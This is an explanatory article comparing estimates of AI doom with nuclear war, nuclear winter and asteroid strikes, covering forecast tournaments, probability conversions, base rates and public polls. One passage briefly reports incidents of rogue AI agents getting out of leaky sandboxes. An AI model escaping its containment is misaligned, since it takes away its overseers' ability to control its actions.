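# Using nuclear winter and other low-probability catastrophes as reference points for estimating the probability of AI doom

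## What is being compared, and on what scale

People who estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe often compare it with a danger they think they understand better, such as a nuclear war, an asteroid strike, or a physics experiment that goes wrong. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A person's own estimate of this probability is called their p(doom), and the danger they compare it with is called the reference point.

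The claim "AI doom is about as likely as nuclear winter" has no fixed meaning as stated. "AI doom" might mean that everyone dies, or that humans lose control of their affairs but live on in comfort. "Nuclear winter" might mean that the sky darkens, or that the darkness also kills everyone. The claim gives no time period for either event, and the AI probability may be conditional on someone building a machine far more capable than today's. Depending on how a speaker interprets the claim, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of thousands, even if nobody's views about AI or nuclear weapons change.

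### Outcome, time limit and conditions

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, lists literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation and humanity's loss of control over society as things people mean by doom. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) wanted to drop the term, partly because people talk past each other when they don't say which outcome they mean. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the future. A reader replying to King thought most discussions were about the next ten years or less.

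Estimates of p(doom) may or may not count loss of control. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on an online forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count human disempowerment as doom, though the sample is too small and self-selected to show how most people use the word. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* points out that permanent disempowerment does fall under existential risk as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, so a person can report a low p(doom) while expecting an existential catastrophe. Stating the outcome along with the number avoids this confusion. *Against "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives 2.6% for misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) killing or disempowering everyone, and separately about 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment that AI brings about in other ways. Someone who asked only for "your p(doom)" might have heard 2.6%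 or, if the answer combined the two estimates, something over 10%.

Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, and the difference matters a good deal for nuclear war. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) began with extinction as a candidate definition but found that it left out cases just as worrying, such as an all-out nuclear war that leaves survivors at subsistence level and after which advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. Greaves therefore explored definitions that include anything about as bad as premature extinction. The practical drawback is that if "catastrophe" depends on how the future actually turns out, people living just after an event cannot be sure whether it was one, since the loss may not prove permanent.

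Body counts are easier to judge, and forecasting contests tend to use them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 forecasters, including specialists and superforecasters, people with top records of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. In the XPT a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in population below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history clearly meets the threshold for catastrophe: Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) use a much lower threshold in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, where a nuclear catastrophe is one that kills at least 10 million people, roughly an eightieth of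 the XPT's figure.

Whether AI or nuclear weapons rank as the greater risk can depend on whether the threshold is catastrophe or extinction. The XPT's superforecasters gave median probabilities of 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 0.074% for nuclear extinction by the same date, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*. Their medians for AI by that date were 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, as Hadshar reported in a companion article written with the institute. The same forecasters therefore considered a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

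Changing the time limit can change an estimate even more. Those superforecasters put the probability of AI extinction at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, which is 3,800 times as high. A longer horizon and a broader outcome can also shrink a disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that people worried about AI and people sceptical of that concern differed by about 20 percentage points on the probability of existential catastrophe this century. For a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including major population decline and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

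Many estimates assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply substitute for human labour across the board. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the XPT, superforecasters raised their median probability of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI arrives by 2070, while AI experts went from 2% to 6%. One of King's readers suggested splitting p(doom) into p(AGI) and p(doom given AGI), which is useful because very different beliefs can produce the same overall number. If doom requires AGI, someone who is sure AGI is coming and thinks it 5% likely to be fatal will give the same 5% estimate as someone who gives AGI a 10% chance and thinks it would kill everyone half the time. Another reader noted that p(doom) also doesn't specify what humanity does about the danger, and that the probability might be a lot lower under effective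 global regulation than under none.

### Two reference points called nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is severe global cooling and darkening after a nuclear war, caused by soot from burning cities. Effective Thesis' *Nuclear war prevention and recovery* explains that smoke and debris block out much of the sunlight. Crops then fail far from any target, so ERA Fellowship's *Nuclear Risk* distinguishes the tens of millions of people the weapons could kill directly from the perhaps billions who could die from the effects on climate and harvests. Nobody has been able to test the models behind such figures, and the XPT's forecasters disagreed sharply about them.

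A nuclear winter is much more likely than a nuclear winter that ends humanity, so the two are different reference points. *Nuclear weapons*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20–50% and the existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01%. The first figure is 2,000 to 5,000 times the second. A nuclear winter needs a nuclear war, so its probability can't exceed the first figure, but it could still be several percent. The probability of a nuclear winter that causes human extinction is near the second figure. An analysis in Scientific American similarly concluded that even a nuclear war started by an AI would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population. Someone who says AI doom is "as likely as nuclear winter" could therefore mean a probability of several percent or one near 0.01%.

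### Percentages, "1 in X" and a logarithmic scale

Small percentages are hard to compare. To most people, 0.38% and 0.074% both look like "well under one percent", though the first is about five times the second. Writing them as 1 in 263 and 1 in 1,351 makes the difference easier to see. When probabilities differ by many factors of ten, a logarithmic scale is better still. In *The Improbability Scale*, Ritchie (2005) proposed one for the general public, which scores an event of probability p as −log₁₀(p). A certain event scores 0, and each additional point means an event is ten times less likely.

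| Probability | 1 in | Score | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.3 | Nuclear war within 100 years, top of 80,000 Hours' range |
| 4% | 25 | 1.4 | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100, XPT superforecasters |
| 0.38% | 263 | 2.4 | AI extinction by 2100, XPT superforecasters |
| 0.27% | 365 | 2.6 | Tomorrow being one's birthday |
| 0.074% | 1,351 | 3.1 | Nuclear extinction by 2100, XPT superforecasters |
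| 0.01% | 10,000 | 4.0 | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war within 100 years, 80,000 Hours |
| 0.00015% | 650,000 | 5.8 | A royal flush in five cards |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 6.0 | AI extinction by 2030, XPT superforecasters |

The scores of independent events can be added to get the score for all of them happening. Ritchie puts being struck by lightning in a given year at 5.4, so being struck on one's birthday comes to 8.0, about the same as winning the Powerball jackpot at 8.1. The scale is much less useful for high probabilities. A p(doom) of 90% and one of 99.99% both score close to zero, even though the chance of survival is a thousand times lower in the second case.

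### From yearly risk to long-run risk

Writers on nuclear war usually give a risk per year, and writers on AI usually give a risk by some date. Putting the two side by side takes a conversion. If an event has probability p each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

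1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A risk of 0.4% a year compounds to 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%, over a century. Adding up the yearly risks gives 40%, which is too high because it counts a century with two wars twice. In an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the same calculation for a yearly risk of 1 in 500 gave around 18%.

The formula can also convert a probability P over n years into an annual probability of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Luisa Rodriguez used this conversion in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), which draws on surveys with different time horizons. For example, experts in one survey had given a nuclear attack a 10% chance within five years, or 2.09% a year. Rodriguez combined expert surveys with the historical record and superforecasters' predictions to estimate a 1.1% annual chance of any nuclear war and a 0.38% annual chance of one between the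 US and Russia, but warned that the figures were "deceptively precise". Over a century, they become about 67% and 32%.

All this holds only if the yearly risk stays the same. For nuclear war that is at least a tolerable approximation, and the XPT forecasts happen to fit it: the superforecasters' medians for nuclear catastrophe work out at roughly 0.06% a year up to 2030, 0.07% from then to 2050 and 0.04% after that. For AI catastrophe the same sum gives about 0.001%, 0.04% and 0.03%, a jump of some thirtyfold after 2030. A single yearly rate for AI would hide the very thing those forecasters believed, that the danger depended on technology nobody had yet built. (They also stopped updating in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so their early figure has aged worst.)

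### Estimating from zero events

Dividing the number of past events by the number of years gives a yearly rate of zero for anything that has never happened, but nobody believes that a nuclear war is impossible. Medical statisticians meet the same problem when a drug trial records no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives their usual answer, the rule of three: if an event did not occur in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, provided n is above about 30. This limit is the probability p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events in n trials. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

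No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If each of the 81 years since then counts as a trial, the upper bound on the chance of such use is 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. The Jeffreys estimate gives a best guess, in effect by adding half an event and half a non-event to the record before dividing. With no events in n trials, it is 0.5/(n + 1), here 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year. Laplace's older rule adds one of each and gives 1.2%.

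The base rate of nuclear catastrophe, meaning how often it has occurred in the relevant set of past cases, depends on what counts as an event. Most XPT forecasters took the rate to be zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than the 10% of humanity that would count as a catastrophe. Some then applied the rule of three, which gives an upper bound on the rate of an event that has not been observed. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave them one or two events in 77 years. Rethink Priorities counted one in 74 years, or 1.4% a year, but gave reasons to distrust that figure, chiefly that in 1945 only one country had the bomb and it did not have to fear retaliation. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one XPT team found such choices made estimates "differ by an order of magnitude, or even more".

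Over a century, the 3.7% annual ceiling becomes 98%, which rules out almost nothing. The Jeffreys estimate of 0.6% a year becomes 46% if one treats the rate as known, but only about 33% if one accounts for uncertainty about the rate, because each further year without the event would be evidence that the rate is low. The formulas also give the same 0.6% for anything that has not happened in 81 years, whether nuclear war or an invasion from Mars. Evidence that one is more likely than the other has to come from outside the count. For extinction, the count is always zero because nobody would be left to record the event.

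### Ranking, base rate, anchor

People use reference points in different ways, and some use them to rank risks. Axios, for example, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun calling p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A ranking like this puts an upper limit on p(doom) but doesn't estimate it, and the less we know about the probability of the reference event, the less informative that limit is. If a nuclear holocaust has a 30% chance this century, doom could be "a lot less likely" and still probable enough to frighten most people.

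Others use the reference point as a base rate, taking the frequency of past events as a starting value for AI. This is a much stronger claim than a ranking, because it puts AI in the same reference class as those events, which are supposed to resemble it. The calculation produces a number even if the class is badly chosen. For example, if the four years since ChatGPT's release count as four trials without doom, the Jeffreys estimate is 10% a year, but that figure comes almost entirely from the half-event the method adds rather than from evidence about AI.

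A number can also act as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it even if it is uninformative, and often without anyone intending it. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that readers of cautious public summaries "come away anchored to the lowest number" in the range, citing a 2017 summary by 80,000 Hours that put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe at between 1% and 10%. Careful forecasters can be anchored too. The XPT's question sheet on nuclear catastrophe listed earlier estimates, including the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120. The tournament's forecasts of nuclear extinction then fell within the range of previous ones, as one would expect whether the earlier estimates were sound or had served as anchors.

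## How public figures and the public rank AI beside nuclear war and asteroids

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, considers AI doom less likely than an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, while Toby Ord considers it far more likely than either. In polls that asked about both AI and nuclear war, more Americans picked nuclear war than AI as the likely cause of humanity's end.

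### Comparisons by named people

In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with human values, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and about 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet. Ord meant these as orders of magnitude and warned that each could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Errors of that size would not change the ranking. If the AI figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

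The evidence behind the three numbers varies widely in quality. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids near Earth's orbit, and craters show how often such objects have hit. An estimate for nuclear war requires judgements about politics and about how soot would affect the climate. For AI, Ord started from a view common among researchers, that machines have about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His overall estimate of 1 in 10 therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance that such machines, if built, would cause an existential catastrophe, a judgement that isn't based on a count of past cases.

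Online lists of p(doom) estimates include LeCun's asteroid comparison, often with "under 0.01%" beside it, but they give no time limit or asteroid size. LeCun seems to have avoided naming an exact number, so a list-maker may have converted his remark into a percentage.

LeCun's "nuclear Holocaust" comparison is more recent, reported by Axios in September 2026 along with his view that any guess at p(doom) is a wild one. A few weeks later Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Despite the headline, "zero concerns" in the article refers to a run of incidents with rogue AI agents, which LeCun blamed on leaky and badly designed sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them). Neither phrase is a probability, since someone can be unworried by a risk of 1 in 1,000,000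 or by one of 1 in 1,000.

LeCun is confident partly because he thinks AI is still limited. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), published in May, he called AI tools "still not very good at reasoning" and expected human-level AI to take "quite a while". If doom requires AI well beyond human level, and such AI is far off, doom in the next few years is very unlikely. This argument is much weaker over a century, and each advance in reasoning weakens it further. By September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps" within a year in AI's autonomy, its ability to carry out cyberattacks and its contribution to AI research.

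Some people inside the AI companies consider AI the greater danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote on X that "No other human activity poses this level of danger", which puts AI above nuclear weapons but gives no number for either. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. His estimate is much more pessimistic than Ord's 10%, which covers a whole century and includes catastrophes that leave survivors.

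Other well-known comparisons are about how much attention the dangers deserve rather than how likely they are. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared LeCun's Turing Award, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Signing it doesn't imply a belief that AI is about as likely as nuclear war to end humanity. A less likely danger can deserve equal priority if its outcome would be worse or if few people are working on it, so people with a p(doom) of 1% and people with a p(doom) of 50% could both sign.

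Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI would hit people "like an asteroid", according to Fortune (2023). He was describing the size of the impact, so the remark doesn't conflict with LeCun's view that an asteroid catastrophe is more likely than an AI one. Axios compared AI with air travel, noting that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This is a good reason to take a 10% p(doom) seriously, but it doesn't help us decide whether 10% is right. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

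### "Under 0.01%" and "less likely than an asteroid"

The percentage attributed to LeCun and the asteroid comparison set different upper limits on the probability. A probability of 0.01% is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids. The two statements are compatible, since a probability below 1 in 1,000,000 is also below 1 in 10,000. But a reader who sees only the percentage could estimate a risk a hundred times higher than one who sees only the comparison.

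The chance of an asteroid strike depends on the asteroid's size. Ord puts the chance of being hit by one between 1 and 10 kilometres across at about 1 in 6,000 in an average century, or 0.017%, which is fairly close to the percentage in the lists. For the coming century Ord lowers this to 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have tracked nearly all of these asteroids and know of none on course to hit. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres across, like the one that killed off the dinosaurs, hits in about 1 in 1.5 million centuries. An object like the one that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908 may arrive every thousand years or so, or about 10% a century. "Less likely than an asteroid strike" could therefore mean less likely than 10% or less likely than one in a million. LeCun presumably meant an asteroid that would kill everyone, but the short version of the remark doesn't make that clear.

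The nuclear comparison sets a much looser limit. If "nuclear Holocaust" means an existential catastrophe, Ord's figure would put p(doom) well below 0.1%. If it means a war that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the limit would instead be the 4% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for the period to 2100. Even 0.1% is a thousand times Ord's figure for asteroids. LeCun probably meant both remarks as ways of calling the risk negligible, with no particular number in mind. Taken literally, they might suggest that he had become far more worried about AI by 2026, but nothing else he said that year supports this.

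Asteroids are still more useful than nuclear war for judging how far two people disagree about AI, because there is little dispute about how often large impacts occur. If LeCun meant an extinction-level impact, his p(doom) is at least 100,000 times lower than Ord's, and almost all of that gap must come from their views on AI. Two people who rank AI differently against nuclear war may agree about AI and disagree about nuclear war.

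### What the polls found

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens about nine things that might end the human race. Of those asked, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to do so, and 44% thought the same of AI. Within days Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults for the single most likely cause of extinction. It found that 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI.

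These results are from a few months after ChatGPT's release, but the ranking had changed very little by August 2025. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 US citizens could choose up to three likely causes of extinction. Nuclear war came first (55%), followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and AI (16%). A zombie apocalypse got 3%. The shares for nuclear war and AI were almost the same as when YouGov asked the question in 2023.

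| Date | Pollster | What people were asked | Nuclear | Asteroid | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Is it at least somewhat likely to end the human race? | 70% | – | 44% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | Are you at least somewhat concerned that it will? | 66% | 37% | 46% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Which single cause of extinction is most likely? | 42% | – | 4% |
| August 2025 | YouGov | Which causes are most likely? (up to three) | 55% | 22% | 16% |

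Nuclear war leads AI by a factor of 1.6 when people rate each danger separately, 3.4 when they can pick three, and more than 10 when they can pick only one. None of these factors is a ratio of probabilities. If everyone put the chance of extinction at 2% from nuclear war and 1.9% from AI, 100% of them would name nuclear war when asked for the single most likely cause.

People also rank dangers differently by likelihood and by concern. In YouGov's 2023 poll, AI ranked fifth of nine for concern, ahead of asteroids, but near the bottom for likelihood, behind asteroids. The likelihood question had no time limit, so some respondents may reasonably have thought an asteroid would eventually wipe out humanity but seen no point in worrying about it.

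More recent polls have mostly asked about AI alone. In a Yahoo survey that YouGov ran in October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). They may not have held this view firmly. In the same survey, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, while 61%, as Android Central (2025) reported, thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", so at least 24% must have thought both were likely. The two beliefs don't necessarily contradict each other, but the overlap suggests that some people call almost any plausible-sounding statement "somewhat likely".

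Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a lower figure of 27% for voters who thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The poll surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, and only 6% of them named AI as one of their top two issues.

Coxon's resignation post followed and drew more than 110 million views. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll from that September in which about two-thirds of over 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

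The 27% and 73% figures come from different questions, so they don't show a rise over four months. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% would probably say no if asked whether extinction is likely, yes if asked whether there is a moderate chance of it, and certainly yes if asked whether they are concerned that AI could threaten survival. The threat also need not come from AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac University found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents.

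YouGov has repeated its question about concern, so it gives a better trend. MarketingProfs reported that 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned in April 2023 that AI would end the human race, and 36% were in late 2024. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that since 2023 concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The August 2025 ranking of AI beside nuclear war predates the wave of publicity about AI extinction, so nuclear war's lead may since have shrunk or disappeared.

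### The availability heuristic

One explanation for nuclear war's lead is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list naming 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had appeared more often, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the one with the famous names, because those names were easier to remember.

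The same thing happens with dangers. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to compare causes of death. Participants thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many. Deaths from asthma, unlike tornadoes, usually don't make the news.

People have no past examples of extinction to recall, so their sense of how likely it is depends on how easily they can imagine it. Steven Sherman and colleagues tested the effect of imagination in 1985 by telling students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and rated themselves more likely to catch it. Others had to imagine vague or unfamiliar symptoms, such as an inflamed liver. They rated themselves less likely to catch it than students who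 had only read the same description, apparently because trying and failing to picture the disease made it seem less likely.

If this carries over to extinction, it should raise people's estimates for nuclear war much more than for AI doom. Most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima and films about the aftermath of a nuclear war. AI doom is much harder to picture, since it involves machines that don't yet exist using methods nobody can specify. Someone who tries to imagine how AI would kill everyone, and can't, may take that as evidence that it won't happen.

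Some of the polling fits this account. In 2023 YouGov asked respondents about the end of the human race before mentioning any particular danger, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the poll, 46% were concerned that AI would end it and 66% that nuclear weapons would. Extinction from nuclear weapons can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, so naming the weapons seems to have brought to mind a danger that many people hadn't considered when they answered the general question. In 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race and found 41% concerned, although nuclear weapons are a technology too. Asteroids may be another case, because films and dinosaurs have made large impacts easy to picture. More people picked an asteroid than AI in August 2025, even though such impacts are known to be extremely rare.

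Other results fit less well. If memories of the Cold War put nuclear war on top, older people should choose it more often, but in YouGov's 2025 poll 61% of adults under 30 chose it, compared with 56% of those over 65. With only two or three hundred people in each group, that gap is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that older people choose nuclear war more often. An unplanned test in 2023 also counts against a strong effect from reminding people of a danger. YouGov asked 20,810 adults about AI and extinction shortly after mentioning fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". It left out those fears in a later, smaller poll, and the share concerned was 46% both times.

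In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Regular users may find an AI disaster easier to imagine, or may know more about what AI can do. They may also be younger, and adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those 65 and older. But in YouGov's 2026 survey, people who had worked in the technology industry were hardly more concerned than everyone else about a technology ending the human race, at 43% compared with 41%.

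### Reasons to fear nuclear war more

People may also have put nuclear war first because they had better evidence for it. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, roughly 12,000 of them exist, and several governments keep some ready to launch. In April 2023, AI capable of killing everyone was a prediction. A careful person could have ranked nuclear war first for these reasons, without being misled by vivid images.

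The XPT's superforecasters also ranked nuclear war above AI for catastrophe, though not for extinction. The public's ranking therefore agrees with theirs if respondents took "the end of the human race" to mean the death of a large part of humanity, but not if they took it to mean that nobody would be left alive.

Fear of nuclear weapons has also been fairly steady, which suggests a settled opinion more than a reaction to the news. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, has asked Americans about North Korea's nuclear programme ten times since 2019. The share in the top two categories of concern was 52% in January 2019 and 51% in February 2026, and it stayed between 45% and 54% throughout. It rose by six points between February and March 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, but a change of that size is not far outside sampling error.

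The opinion may be settled without being well informed. In the same February 2026 poll, 52% had that level of concern about Russia's nuclear programme, almost the same share as for North Korea's, although Russia has around a hundred times as many warheads. The size of the arsenal should matter a great deal to anyone worried about extinction. North Korea may seem more likely to use a weapon, which would be a good reason to fear an attack but not the end of humanity. When YouGov (2026) asked about particular countries in July, 85% were concerned about North Korea having nuclear weapons, but only 60% correctly identified it as a country that has them.

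The two explanations are hard to separate because the same facts support both. Hiroshima is easy to remember, and it is also evidence that governments will use nuclear weapons. To tell which matters more, a researcher would have to make a danger easier to picture without giving people new information about it, as Sherman and colleagues did with the symptoms. Ordinary polls can't do this. The same problem applies to the high figures for AI in autumn 2026. Coxon's post gave the public some information about what AI researchers believe, but it also meant that millions of people had just been reading about AI extinction.

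## How likely nuclear winter is, and how likely it is to end humanity

Nuclear winter could end humanity only if a series of events all happened. Countries would have to fight a large nuclear war. The weapons would have to set cities on fire, the fires would have to carry soot into the stratosphere, and the soot would have to cool the Earth enough to ruin harvests. The famine would then have to kill everyone, including people in places that could still grow food. The probability of the whole series is the product of the probabilities of each event, given that the earlier ones have happened.

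Climate scientists understand the cooling fairly well. They know much less about how modern cities burn, and there is very little evidence about whether anyone would survive a famine on that scale. Published estimates of the chance that nuclear war ends humanity within about a century range from 1% to less than one in a billion.

### Nuclear war

The best recent evidence on the chance of nuclear war is a survey in which Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, while a sample of the US public gave 10%. The median participant among the experts and superforecasters spent nine hours on the study's two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. If the annual risk stayed the same for a century, the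 total risk over that century would be 23% using the experts' figure, 5% using the superforecasters' and 41% using the public's.

The risk of a nuclear catastrophe probably won't stay the same. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would roughly double that risk. Participants thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. Experts also thought six policies, including a secure network for leaders to communicate in a crisis, would together halve the risk. So the reference point can change a lot within a few years, depending on what a small number of governments do.

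The survey came out in October 2024, and newer forecasts are scarce. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) argues that nuclear war has become much more likely since 2017, but doesn't estimate by how much. Ross cites worse relations between the US and China, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Israel's military operations and repeated border crises between India and Pakistan. In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet warned of a "non-zero" risk that nuclear war and the famine after it would wipe out humanity this century. But according to Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, the commission took its odds from the XPT, whose forecasts were by then four years old.

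Older surveys vary widely. Williams and colleagues list one from 1997 in which 11 nuclear experts gave a median of 29% for the use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, or about 0.7% a year. A group of 23 non-experts gave almost the same answer, 30%. In 2005, 79 security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%, or 2.2% a year. No attack came, but this is only weak evidence that the experts were too worried, because their estimate implied an 80% chance of no attack.

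Medians also don't show how far apart individual answers are. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear detonation over London in the following month. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, a factor of four million. The question was about one city and one month, so it doesn't follow that forecasters disagree this much about the chance of a nuclear war somewhere in the world over several decades.

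The Carnegie researchers then ran three workshops in which 36 forecasters and experts considered imaginary crises in 2029 between the US and China, Russia or North Korea. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of escalation through five further stages:

1. another 100 deaths
2. an adversary putting its nuclear forces on alert
3. an adversary using a nuclear weapon in the region
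4. the US using one
5. a nuclear strike on a US state

The participants' estimates of the chance that one of the China crises would reach the last stage, all-out nuclear war, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, one participant would expect such a war after eleven seconds, and another would expect to wait more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Much of this spread can come from multiplication. Someone who thinks each of the five stages has a 10% chance of following from the previous one gets 1 in 100,000 for the whole sequence, while someone who thinks each has a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each stage becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the outcome. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the very smallest estimates probably all mean "this won't happen", but the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in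 10 billion is real. Disagreements grow in the same way in every other estimate that multiplies a series of uncertain steps, including the chain from nuclear war to extinction.

### A large exchange

Many of the nuclear wars that experts worry about would be too small to cause a full nuclear winter. Williams and colleagues found that participants spread the risk fairly evenly over five possible conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the US, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Only the US and Russia have thousands of warheads. A war between India and Pakistan could still kill tens of millions of people and cool the climate, though it would cool it much less than a US-Russia war would.

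The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by Congress, sets out four scenarios for researchers to study, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. The scenarios assume that a country would use about half its arsenal and keep the rest to defend itself against others. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire everything, and many assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than exist today. The worst case in the best-known recent study of famine, published in 2022, still involves 4,400 detonations, more than twice the number in the Academies' largest scenario.

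In early 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear detonation as an act of war before 2050 at 29%. If at least one detonation killed someone, they gave a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations and an 11% chance of more than 1,000. The probability of a "large" exchange therefore depends a lot on how many detonations count as large.

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which looks for promising causes for donors to fund, estimated the chance of at least 100 nuclear detonations in the US, Russia or China at 0.0991% a year, or about 9.4% over a century. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that works on feeding people after a nuclear war, thought this was too low. It also argued that a war that reached 100 detonations would probably go much further, because countries would be under pressure to "use or lose" their land-based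 missiles. The analyst behind the estimate had asked two experts how far such a war would go. One thought that a war involving the US or Russia would have an 80–90% chance of passing 1,000 detonations, while the other gave more weight to a war that stopped in the hundreds.

### Burning cities and soot

Most of the scientific dispute is about soot. Nuclear explosions start fires over a wide area, and if there is enough fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm with a powerful column of rising hot air. Soot that stays in the lower atmosphere settles or comes down with the rain within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight also heats the dark particles, which warms the air around them and lifts them higher.

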